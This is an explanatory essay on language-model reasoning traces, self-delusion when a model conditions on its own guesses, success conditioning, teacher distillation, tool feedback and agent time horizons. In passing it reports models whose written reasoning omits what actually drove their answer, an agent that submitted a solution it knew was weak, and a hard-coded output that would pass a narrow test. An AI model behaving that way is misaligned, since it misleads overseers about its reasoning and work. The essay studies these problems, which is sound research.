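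Even models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. On scattered walls, about 19 per cent of one model's correct paths followed an invalid trace. Reinforcement learning raised that model's accuracy from 56 to 89 per cent, but it also raised this share to 57 per cent. The corridor model's traces didn't deteriorate in this way. The validity test also rejects a whole trace of thousands of tokens for one bad line, so a model that writes an invalid trace and then a correct path hasn't necessarily ignored the trace.

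The swapped traces can't have produced the rise from 10 to 83 per cent by passing results from one step to the next. Training paired each maze with an unrelated trace, so what the model learned to write contains almost no information about the maze it has to solve. The network may instead learn facts from the traces that are true of every maze, such as which cells are next to each other, or the traces may provide extra positions for parallel computation, as filler tokens do. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that intermediate tokens work like additions to the prompt that make a problem look more like the training data. The models could also do some of the work one step at a time while answering, because the path itself is a series of written steps.

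These experiments show that an improvement from writing steps doesn't prove that a model of any size uses what the steps mean. But they don't show that large reasoning models ignore that meaning. In the swapped dataset used to train the small models, the traces had nothing to do with the mazes, so using a trace's content wouldn't have helped. Larger models have learned from text in which earlier steps are usually relevant. In the grid world, gpt-oss-20b mostly followed reasoning pasted in from another position, which it wouldn't have done if it ignored the content.

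The Qwen3-8B results also fit the group's conclusion less well than the paper suggests. Fine-tuning on correct traces beat fine-tuning on swapped ones on every kind of maze tested, by 23 percentage points on long corridors, and swapped traces mostly did slightly worse than no traces. Valmeekam and colleagues call the results largely consistent with those from the small models, and stress that fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved the model. They suspect that the model had seen mazes in pretraining and only needed to learn the answer format. If so, that improvement may have little to do with traces, which makes the comparison between correct and swapped traces more important.

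Other studies of pretrained models give more support to the view of Kambhampati and colleagues. They report that when their group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, training on incorrect intermediate steps led to better answers than training on correct ones. They also cite work in which a model improved after learning from chains of thought full of wrong arithmetic. But in all of these experiments, researchers chose the traces and trained the model to imitate them. Reasoning models mostly get their habits from reinforcement learning on chains they wrote themselves, and researchers can't swap those chains between problems without changing the training method.

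### A model choosing between two proofs

Suppose a model has to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. It starts with induction, which means showing that if the claim holds for one number, it also holds for the next. It works out that

$$(n+1)^3 - (n+1) = (n^3 - n) + 3n(n+1)$$

and writes that it would still have to show that *n*(*n* + 1) is even. It then notices that *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), a product of three numbers in a row. One of them must be divisible by 3 and at least one must be even. The model writes "so factoring is simpler" and drops induction.

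A researcher can test whether both methods were open at the start by running the same prompt 100 times. If 60 runs end with factoring and 40 with induction, the prompt alone didn't settle the choice, so both were open. A probe that reads the activations before the first written token couldn't tell the two groups of runs apart, because those activations are the same every time. At most, it could estimate the odds of each method. But a model that picked a method at random with those odds would also produce a 60–40 split, so the variation doesn't show that the model deliberated.

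The researcher could test whether the extra work counted against induction because of what it means by adding to the prompt that *n*(*n* + 1) is known to be even. This removes the objection to induction, although the model might well write much the same words. If the model now stays with induction more often, and paraphrasing the original prompt has no such effect, its choice depends on how the consideration bears on the problem. The depressive would fail such a test, because his gloomy thought follows the cheerful one whether or not the two are connected. The corrupted-trace experiments concern this condition, and they are a reason to test it directly rather than infer it from better answers.

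The possibility of revision is the easiest condition to observe, since this model abandoned a method it had started. But a single case could be a habit of style, like the rechecks that nearly always confirm the first answer. The researcher would need to know whether the model switches methods when induction isn't working, and only then. Results vary a lot between models. In the grid world, gpt-oss-20b often changed its preferred move, whereas models without reasoning training tend to leave their own errors uncorrected.

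The Taking Condition is harder to apply. The model wrote "so", and Boghossian thinks people use this word to signal that they take their premises to justify their conclusion. McHugh and Way reply that the word may only indicate that someone is making an inference. A model may also write "so" because it is a likely word at that point in a proof. Researchers could look inside the network for a representation of "this favours factoring" and change it to see whether the model's choice changes. A positive result would show that the model has something like taking in Chalmers's generalized sense, but not that it is a thinker who takes anything to be the case. No test of the model's behaviour can settle that question, because the two sides could agree on every output and still disagree about whether the model is such a thinker.

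The same goes for responsibility. If the proof is bad, people will blame the developer, or themselves for not checking it. They might start to treat models differently, but that decision wouldn't show how models choose a proof. McHugh and Way's weaker condition doesn't have this problem. A model that passes the test with the added fact is treating the extra work as a reason against induction, at least in that kind of problem.

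### People also decide early and rationalise

It would be unfair to require models to explain their own behaviour accurately when people rarely do. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on how badly people explain their own behaviour. In one of its experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. The models that followed a professor's hint without mentioning the professor behaved similarly.

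People also let their conclusions influence their reasoning. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. People are more likely to draw a conclusion they know to be true, whether or not it follows from the premises. Some errors are nearly universal. Told that no artists are bakers and that all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. In a study of 139 people, only 3 per cent of answers gave the valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists.

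According to an influential theory that Eisape and colleagues use, people reason by imagining a few individuals who fit the premises and drawing a first conclusion from them. More careful reasoners then look for a counterexample and give up the conclusion if they find one. If the theory is right, even careful people settle on an answer early, so an early answer in a model's activations is weak evidence against deliberation. Whether the later search can overturn that answer matters much more.

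Eisape and colleagues found that PaLM 2, a family of language models from 2023, made many of the same errors as people. The largest versions fitted the theory's more careful kind of reasoning better than the smaller ones did. But a model that learned from human text would probably pick up human errors even if it produced them in a different way, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the process is the same. For 37 of the 64 possible syllogisms, the right answer is that nothing follows. The models almost never gave this answer when asked to think step by step. People were also reluctant to give it, but much less so.

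Some of the evidence that models rationalise looks stronger than the evidence about people simply because models are easier to study. A researcher can resample a model's reasoning from the same point as often as needed, but psychologists have to compare different people or retest someone who has already made the choice once.

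## Why a model's own actions are not evidence about the world

A person who guesses an answer usually knows it was a guess, but a language model's guess goes into its context as ordinary text. Much of the text the model learned from was written by people who knew something about their subject, so the model may continue as if an informed person had supplied the answer. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and happens to write "Maxwell". The model then continues as if Maxwell were the author.

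Self-delusion occurs when a model treats an action it generated as evidence about a hidden fact. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that even a perfect predictor makes this mistake. It comes from how the training data arose, so a larger model or more data of the same kind wouldn't remove it. The self-conditioning effect is a different problem, in which errors in the context lead to more errors.

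### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand.

Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, *A* the box that someone opens, and *O* the outcome, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

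$$P(\Theta=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid \Theta=1)\,P(\Theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta} P(A=1 \mid \Theta=\theta)\,P(\Theta=\theta)} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The model therefore expects the prize with probability 1, and as a prediction about the expert this is correct.

Now suppose the model chooses instead of the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time. If it picks box 1 and applies the same formula to its own choice, it again assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box. It would have assigned the same probability to box 2 if it had picked that one.

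The model would have been equally likely to pick box 1 wherever the prize was. The correct calculation therefore uses the same probability for the choice under both arrangements:

$$P(\Theta=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(A=1)) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12$$

$$P(O=+1 \mid \mathrm{do}(A=1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(O=+1 \mid \theta, A=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

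**Conditioning on its own choice, the model is certain of the prize. Treating the choice as an intervention, it correctly expects the prize half the time.**

### Conditioning and intervening

The do-operator, written do(*a*), means that something sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain it with a garden sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. The sprinkler and the rain together determine how slippery the pavement is. The probability of any combination of the four is therefore

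$$P(\text{season}) \times P(\text{sprinkler} \mid \text{season}) \times P(\text{rain} \mid \text{season}) \times P(\text{pavement} \mid \text{sprinkler}, \text{rain})$$

A visitor who finds the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but a visitor who turns it on learns nothing about the season from doing so, although the pavement still gets wet. To calculate the effect of an intervention, one deletes the factor that normally determines the variable, here *P*(sprinkler | season), and keeps all the others.

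In the prize-or-frog problem, the location of the prize is a confounder, a common cause of two other variables. It determines which box the expert opens, and it also affects what is inside the opened box. After an action and its outcome, the two ways of updating give

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta) \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

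The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its total over all values of θ gives the probabilities. The second formula leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the evidence from the action itself, but keeps the evidence from the outcome. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second formula correctly implies that the prize is in box 2. The first formula gives both boxes a weight of zero, because the expert never finds a frog.

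The problem disappears if the model can see where the prize is. It then has nothing left to infer from its choice, and conditioning and intervening give the same prediction:

$$P(O \mid \Theta, A) = P(O \mid \Theta, \mathrm{do}(A))$$

Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small when the context nearly reveals the hidden fact. A model that summarises a document in its prompt should therefore be at less risk than one that names the author of an obscure paper. The hidden fact can also be something about the writer, such as an intention or an unwritten calculation.

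A model can't tell from the records alone which update is right. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The records would look the same, with the prize always in the opened box, but a model that picks box 1 should be certain of finding the prize there. To update correctly, the model has to know whether the prize's location caused the choice or the choice caused the location.

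### Many rounds

An agent usually acts more than once, and a false inference from one action can affect the next. To avoid this, Ortega and colleagues have the model treat all its past actions as interventions and all past observations as ordinary evidence:

$$a_{t+1} \sim P(A_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_1, \dots, a_t),\, o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

They illustrate this with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best but is a little careless, choosing it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model has to imitate the expert without knowing the best arm. If its first choice is arm 3, the two rules give very different probabilities that arm 3 is the best:

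| | Conditioning on the choice | Treating it as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing arm 3, before the outcome | 60% | 20% |
| If it pays out | 82% | 43% |
| If it pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

When the model conditions on its own actions, a failed pull of arm 3 raises the probability it assigns to arm 3 being the best. The expert is six times as likely to choose an arm if it is the best, but a pull is only three times as likely to fail if the arm isn't the best. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm.

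The simulation results were consistent with this arithmetic. In one of three runs with conditioning, the model chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. In another it mostly chose a different wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. With interventions, the model was mainly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs. In effect, it sampled a guess about the best arm from its current beliefs and then did what the expert would do if that guess were right, which is a standard method called Thompson sampling.

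### Choosing actions by assuming success

Another way to turn a predictor into an agent is to label each recorded run as a success or a failure, train a model on the labelled runs, and then start a new run with the success label. The model then generates actions that are likely in successful runs. Decision Transformers, which Douglas and colleagues use in their experiments, work roughly this way.

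Ortega and colleagues object that setting the label to "success" is itself an action, and conditioning on it can also lead the model to false conclusions. Suppose the box-opening records come from a player who picks at random without knowing where the prize is. The player wins half the runs, and in every winning run the prize was in the opened box. A model that conditions on winning will therefore predict a win, but its real chance is still a half.

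This doesn't make the method useless. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what it achieves. If π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s* in the recorded runs, the new probability is

$$\pi_{+}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

*Q* is the chance of success after taking that action, and *V* is the average chance of success in that situation. Actions that do better than average become more likely. Russo proves that the new policy, or rule for choosing actions, is never worse than the old one. But the gain can be tiny. If two arms pay out 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the recorded player chose them equally often, the success rate rises only from 50 to 50.005 per cent. Successful runs also involve good luck, and the new policy can copy the actions in those runs but "cannot re-create" the luck.

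Russo's guarantee assumes that the recorded player used only information contained in *s*. The prize-or-frog expert uses information that is not in *s*. The expert wins every time, but a model that conditions on the expert's success wins half the time.

### Expecting a less capable successor

Douglas and colleagues found a related problem that doesn't require any hidden fact about the world. In this problem, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, the model chooses its current action as if a less capable agent would choose its later ones.

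Their example is a game in which a player picks ♦ or ♥ three times. Picking ♦ all three times always wins. Starting with ♥ wins half the time, whatever comes next. Starting with ♦ and picking ♥ later always loses. The best opening is therefore ♦, followed by ♦ twice more.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Those who open with ♦ win a quarter of the time, because they usually spoil the sequence. Those who open with ♥ win half the time. Among the winners, therefore,

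$$P(\text{♦ first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

When conditioned on winning, the model opens with ♦ only a third of the time. If it does, it always chooses the next two cards correctly, since only diamonds can still win. The model usually avoids this opening, even though it is the best one, because the random players did not reliably follow it with the right cards.

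Retraining the model on its own successful games fixes this, because the records then show how well the model itself plays after ♦. Applying the formula above repeatedly gives:

| Rounds of success conditioning | Opens with ♦ | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 89% | 94% |

The first round of retraining makes the opening worse even though the model wins more often, and only later rounds correct it. Douglas and colleagues proved that such retraining ends in an optimal policy for games of fixed length. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves convergence for a broad class of problems and works out how fast it can be. The limit is the best policy that uses only actions the original player sometimes took, so the method never discovers an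 action missing from the records. It can also be slow, and with Russo's two nearly equal arms it would take about 230 rounds to choose the better arm 99 per cent of the time.

Douglas and colleagues also tested retraining on noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play against random moves. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 0.71 when moving first, and 0.83 after two rounds of fine-tuning on its own games. However, their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, and for the first player it ended slightly higher than it began. This doesn't contradict their proof, which only shows that incoherence disappears in the limit. But the experiment is stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so by reducing incoherence.

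### The padlock experiment

To test self-delusion, Douglas and colleagues built a game around a padlock with 15 switches. The switches start in random positions, a player flips one per turn, and the lock opens when all 15 match a secret code. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the other five change at random.

The researchers trained a small transformer on games played by experts who knew the whole code. The model could learn the ten fixed positions but could not determine the other five. In the training games, the lock always opened once the expert had flipped the last necessary switch. So when the model flipped some of the unknown switches itself, it predicted that the lock would open, as if an expert who knew the code had flipped them.

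The researchers then let the model play, recorded whether the lock opened, and fine-tuned the model on these games. They measured delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance. A model that predicted a 100% chance of success when the true chance was one in four would score 1.386.

| Model | Delusion | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
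| Then fine-tuned on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

Fine-tuning cut delusion almost eightfold but hardly changed how often the model won. A player who flips the five unknown switches one after another tries six of their 32 combinations and would succeed 19 per cent of the time, so neither model seems to have searched much beyond that. Fine-tuning mostly trained the model to treat the code as unknown. A model trained without the expert games learned almost nothing useful, which supports the usual practice of training first on other people's records and then on the model's own experience.

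### Why the model's own results supply the distinction

Fine-tuning on its own games doesn't give the model a new formula. It still learns by ordinary prediction, but on data in which conditioning gives the right answer. In the expert's records, the prize is always in the opened box. If the model instead picks boxes at random and records what it finds, half the records for each box will show a prize and half a frog:

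$$P_{\text{own}}(O=+1 \mid A=1) = \sum_{\theta} P(O=+1 \mid \theta, A=1)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac12$$

This equals the result for an intervention. The model had no information about the hidden fact when it chose, so its choices are independent of that fact in the new data. This works without giving the model the prize's location or an explanation of causation.

The new data must include real outcomes, though. If a model writes that Maxwell is the author and a developer adds that text to a later training set, nothing in the text corrects the guess. Ortega and colleagues warn that training on such text only confirms a model's delusions. The hidden fact also has to vary between attempts, because the model could memorise the padlock's code if it never changed.

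A model that trains on both expert text and its own output has to tell them apart, because the same sentence can be evidence if an expert wrote it but guesswork if the model did. Ortega and colleagues suggest thinking of a word and the model's own version of that word as two different symbols. The turn markers in chat systems could help a model learn this difference, but only if training shows that the two kinds of text have different consequences.

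Reinforcement learning with checked answers partly meets these conditions, so it should reduce self-delusion on the kinds of task it covers. There is less reason to expect training on maths problems to teach a model to doubt its guess about who wrote a paper.

### Learning from a teacher who sees the answer

Ortega and colleagues proposed another remedy, counterfactual teaching. The model picks its own action and continues from it, but the training loss compares its prediction with what an informed expert would have done at that point. The expert must be available during training to respond to the model's actions. Recordings aren't enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after a different action.

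*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews on-policy self-distillation, a recent method for training language models. A model, called the student, writes an attempt at a problem. A copy of the model that can also see the solution, called the teacher, then gives its own probabilities for each next token in the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student wrote the attempt, the earlier tokens don't reflect the teacher's knowledge of the solution, and the student shouldn't learn to read them as if they did.

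Seeing the solution can give the teacher a large advantage. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a teacher that took over failed attempts reached the right answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the student and 32 per cent for a teacher given an unrelated solution. But the student can't see the solution when it works alone, so at best it can match the teacher's average behaviour over all the solutions that fit what it sees. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), a larger model can't close this gap, and further training can lead the student to memorise links between particular questions and answers.

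*PAST* (2026) proves with a small example that a student can learn nothing from the average of a teacher's actions. The task is to write a string of identical bits, either all zeros or all ones. The student starts by writing random bits. The teacher sees the student's finished string and repeats its last bit at every position, so it always succeeds. But the student doesn't know the last bit while it is writing, and 0 and 1 are equally likely, so it learns to keep writing random bits. With ten bits, its chance of success is 1 in 512.

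In this game, a model trained on the teacher's finished strings would do better, because it would learn to repeat its own first bit and would always succeed. Treating that bit as information about the teacher's hidden bit would be a delusion, but it would lead to the right action because the task rewards consistency. Avoiding false inferences is therefore not enough, and a good agent also has to learn which actions lead to success.

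A teacher that already has the answer also doesn't show the student how to find it. Robert and Qader describe work in which training reasoning models on such a teacher lowered their accuracy by up to 17 per cent in relative terms. The proposed explanation is that the teacher doesn't need words like "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to use them less, even though it still needs to explore.

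### Evidence from large language models

Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test directly whether large language model agents infer a hidden fact from their own guesses. Such a test would have to randomise a fact withheld from the model, let the model choose, and compare the chance of success it predicts with the actual chance. It would also have to check whether the model predicts the same chance when it is told that an informed person made the choice.

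Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or hiding it. In some trials the model also got advice, supposedly from another model. Across all trials, the model changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was shown. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model saw its first answer and got no advice, it never changed its answer.

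The model's own answer gave it no new information about the city, so its confidence shouldn't have risen. Self-delusion would explain the rise, but a learned habit of being consistent could equally explain it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its right answer with the wrong one. The model then rejected the displayed answer 74.5 per cent of the time, so it wasn't just copying. This result also fits the theory's prediction that a previous answer matters less when the relevant fact is visible.

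The grid-world experiment by Okcu and colleagues is further from a direct test. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning falsely stating that it had looked at the grid again, and this usually changed its next move. But the grid was in the prompt, so the model could have checked the claim.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models slot-machine games with a history of random choices in which one action appeared many times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, even when it paid badly. Because the choices were random, their frequency was not evidence that the action worked, as it would have been if an expert had made them. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action only 14 per cent of the time, though it tended to settle too early on whatever had paid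 best so far. The researchers suspect that models learn to copy frequent actions from supervised pretraining. The models explored more after reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and its results.

That improvement may not be general. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that in similar games, reinforcement learning and imitation of expert play both raised overall performance, but the trained models were more likely than the original ones to stop exploring too early and miss the best arm altogether.

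## What tools and environments add to the loop

In ordinary work, tools give a model the kind of information that payouts gave it in the slot-machine games. A model with a terminal can run its Fibonacci function and read the result instead of predicting it.

### One episode, step by step

Suppose a small software project contains this Python function:

```python
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n - 1):
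        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

The project's two tests require `fib(0)` to be 0 and `fib(10)` to be 55. One fails, and a user asks an agent to fix the code. The table lists text in the order it enters the context. "World" marks text that the runtime got by running something outside the model.

| Step | New text in the context | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the request | Developer and user |
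| 2 | A sentence about running the tests first, then a call to the terminal tool | Model |
| 3 | One test passes, but `fib(10)` returned 34 | World |
| 4 | A call to open the file | Model |
| 5 | The code of the function | World |
| 6 | Reasoning that the function stops one number early, an edit that changes `return a` to `return b`, and a call to rerun the tests | Model |
| 7 | `fib(10)` now returns 55, but `fib(0)` returns 1 | World |
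| 8 | Reasoning that the loop should run once more, an edit that restores `return a` and changes `range(n - 1)` to `range(n)`, and another test run | Model |
| 9 | Both tests pass | World |
| 10 | A short report to the user, without a tool call | Model |

After step 2, the runtime runs the tests and appends their output, marked as a tool result. The cycle of call and result repeats until the model replies without a tool call or the episode reaches a time or token limit.

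The results in steps 5 and 7 help in different ways. Nothing in the prompt determines the code in step 5, so the model couldn't have worked it out by reasoning for longer. The failure in step 7 follows from the code, so the model could have found it by tracing `fib(0)` by hand, where the loop never runs and `b` is still 1. But running the test is more reliable than tracing the code, and it works even if the model doesn't suspect a problem.

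The two sources are harder to separate than they appear in the table. If the model opens the file again after step 8, the tool returns a line that the model wrote. If the model also wrote the tests, a pass shows only that the code matches the model's understanding of the task. Treating the edits as evidence that the code is right would be self-delusion.

This pattern comes from ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting had models reason without acting, while other systems had them act without writing down any reasoning. Yao and colleagues put a few example episodes in the prompt to show the model how to combine the two. How much the thoughts contribute is less clear. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues that the content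 of the thoughts mattered less than how closely the examples resembled the task.

### How much feedback is worth

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. If it writes out all ten steps without seeing any results, its chance of completing the task is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Now suppose the model learns of every failure at once, a failed step does no damage, and the model can retry it once with the same 90 per cent chance. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1 per cent of the time:

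$$(1-0.1^2)^{10} = 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

The ten steps take about eleven attempts on average, so roughly 10 per cent more attempts raise the success rate from 35 to 90 per cent, even though the model is no better at any single attempt.

Each of these assumptions can fail. Let *d* be the share of failures that the model detects, *h* the share of those that do no lasting damage, and *r* the chance that a retry works. The chance of getting through one step is then

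$$s = 0.9 + 0.1 \times d \times h \times r$$

| What happens to failed steps | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learns of them | 90% | 35% |
| It detects all of them, none does damage, and 90% of retries work | 99% | 90% |
| The same, but it detects only half | 94.5% | 57% |
| The same, but one in five does lasting damage | 97.2% | 75% |
| The same, but only half of the retries work | 95% | 60% |
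| The same, but the retry always repeats the mistake | 90% | 35% |
| The same, but the error message is so helpful that 99% of retries work | 99.9% | 99% |

How well an agent detects errors depends on the check it uses. If the project had tested only `fib(10)`, the agent would have stopped after the first edit, which broke `fib(0)`. A line that returns 55 whenever *n* is 10 would also pass that test. A check that rejects correct work does less harm here, because the model can usually redo the step. If the check rejected a tenth of correct steps, success over ten steps would fall from 90 to about 83 per cent.

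An agent that fails a task will often fail again if it simply starts over. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Starting over would help only with the mixed group. These runs were independent, so the agent couldn't use what had gone wrong before, whereas an error message can show it what to change.

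The runtime can offer a closed loop, but the agent also has to use the feedback. METR (February 2026) describes a task in which the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script and forgot to print the results, so it learned nothing from them. In another run, the model made a four-step plan and realised only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, but submitted it anyway.

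### Real and imagined feedback

Trying an action can be slow, expensive or irreversible, so some agents first have the model predict what each possible action would lead to. WebDreamer, a 2025 system for web tasks, raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 26 to 37 per cent this way. Its developers credited what the model had learned about how websites respond, but Chen and Chen point out that the same model writes and evaluates the predictions, so they may contain only information the model already had.

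Their study, from November 2026, used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has to find household objects, sometimes heat, cool or clean them, and put them somewhere. At each decision the agent has four possible actions. The model writes a note about each one, then rates the action from 1 to 9 after reading the note. The agent takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$s_k = \sum_{r=1}^{9} r\; p(r \mid h_t, a_k, n_k)$$

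Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $a_k$ is one of the actions and $n_k$ is the note about it. Chen and Chen changed only the notes. They used a planning program with access to every object's location to find the best action at each of 1,590 decisions. The table gives the percentage of decisions on which each model chose the best action.

| Note about each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
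|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral text of the same length as the prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The purpose of the action | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| The model's own prediction of the result | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The model's predictions, shuffled among the actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The real result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| The real result, with success and failure reversed | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

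The neutral text controls for the effect of having more to read, and the real results measure how much a perfect prediction would help. Real results improved performance by 8 to 11 percentage points and false ones reduced it, so the models were using the notes. But the models' own predictions helped no more than the neutral text.

In one example, the Llama agent is standing at a bin that contains the CD it needs. Without notes, it correctly rates taking the CD highest, at 7.34, and rates going to the bin, where it already is, at 6.82. The model predicts that if it went to the bin, it would arrive and see the CD. With this prediction as the note, the rating for going to the bin rises to 7.47, and the agent chooses that useless move. When the note is instead the game's real response, "Nothing happens," the rating falls to 5.04.

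The most important thing to predict was whether an action would work at all. Llama predicted success for 86 per cent of impossible actions. The two larger models did so for only about a quarter, but most of the impossible actions they identified were ones they had already rated lowest. Predictions from Qwen, a better-informed model, raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points but didn't help Gemma.

Real results had the largest advantage over imagined ones when the agent had to look somewhere new. They raised accuracy on these decisions by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own predictions changed it by −3 to +2 points. A model may be able to predict that a mug is likely to be in a cupboard, but it can't predict which cupboard without looking.

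Over whole games, the models' own predictions did help. Qwen solved 109 of 134 games without notes, 121 with notes containing its own predictions, and 119 with notes containing the real result of every possible action. Every version was closed-loop, because the agent still got the game's real response after each move. The notes only affected which move it tried next.

Most of Qwen's predictions were wrong. When it went somewhere new because it had predicted that the target object was there, it found the object 32 per cent of the time. That was twice the usual rate for a first visit, so the predictions did contain some general knowledge of where things tend to be. But Qwen also solved 117 games with notes that only repeated what it had last seen in each place, and these notes account for two thirds of the improvement. When the researchers shuffled its predictions among the actions, it solved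 only 102 games.

Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions help mainly by restating what the agent already knows when it needs that information. As the history gets longer, the agent has more trouble finding the line recording that a shelf was empty. A prediction about going back to the shelf repeats that information next to the choice. The agent made fewer return visits when it wrote predictions.

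This explanation fits Qwen better than Gemma. Gemma solved 95 games without notes, 103 with its own predictions and 97 with reminders of what it had seen, and the improvement from reminders wasn't statistically significant. It solved 104 when it took the first action it generated without rating any options, so its predictions only offset the harm from the rating procedure. The study also uses only one text game, one-move lookahead and fairly small models, with Qwen's thinking mode turned off. A large reasoning model might predict results much better.

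Simulated feedback can teach an agent something new if the simulator has learned from real results. The Qwen Team trained a language model on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other environments, as it describes in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). An ordinary agent model learns to choose the next action, but this one learns to predict the next observation:

$$\hat o_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

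The prompt *c* describes the environment, and the rest of the input is the record of observations and actions so far. Another model can then practise in the simulated environment. The Qwen Team found that this simulated practice produced larger gains than practice in real environments alone.

The simulator lets developers request rare problems, such as a software package that downloads normally but fails to unpack because the disk is full. This result is compatible with Chen and Chen's, because the simulator's records contain information that the agent lacks, much as Qwen's predictions contained information that Llama lacked. The agent could also learn the simulator's mistakes. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, likewise expect agents' own interactions to become useful training data if people or programs check and filter them.

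### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the tasks agents can complete. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert would need. This human time is a measure of the task's difficulty, and the agent itself usually works several times faster than a person.

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that can be written as

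$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for a task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon.

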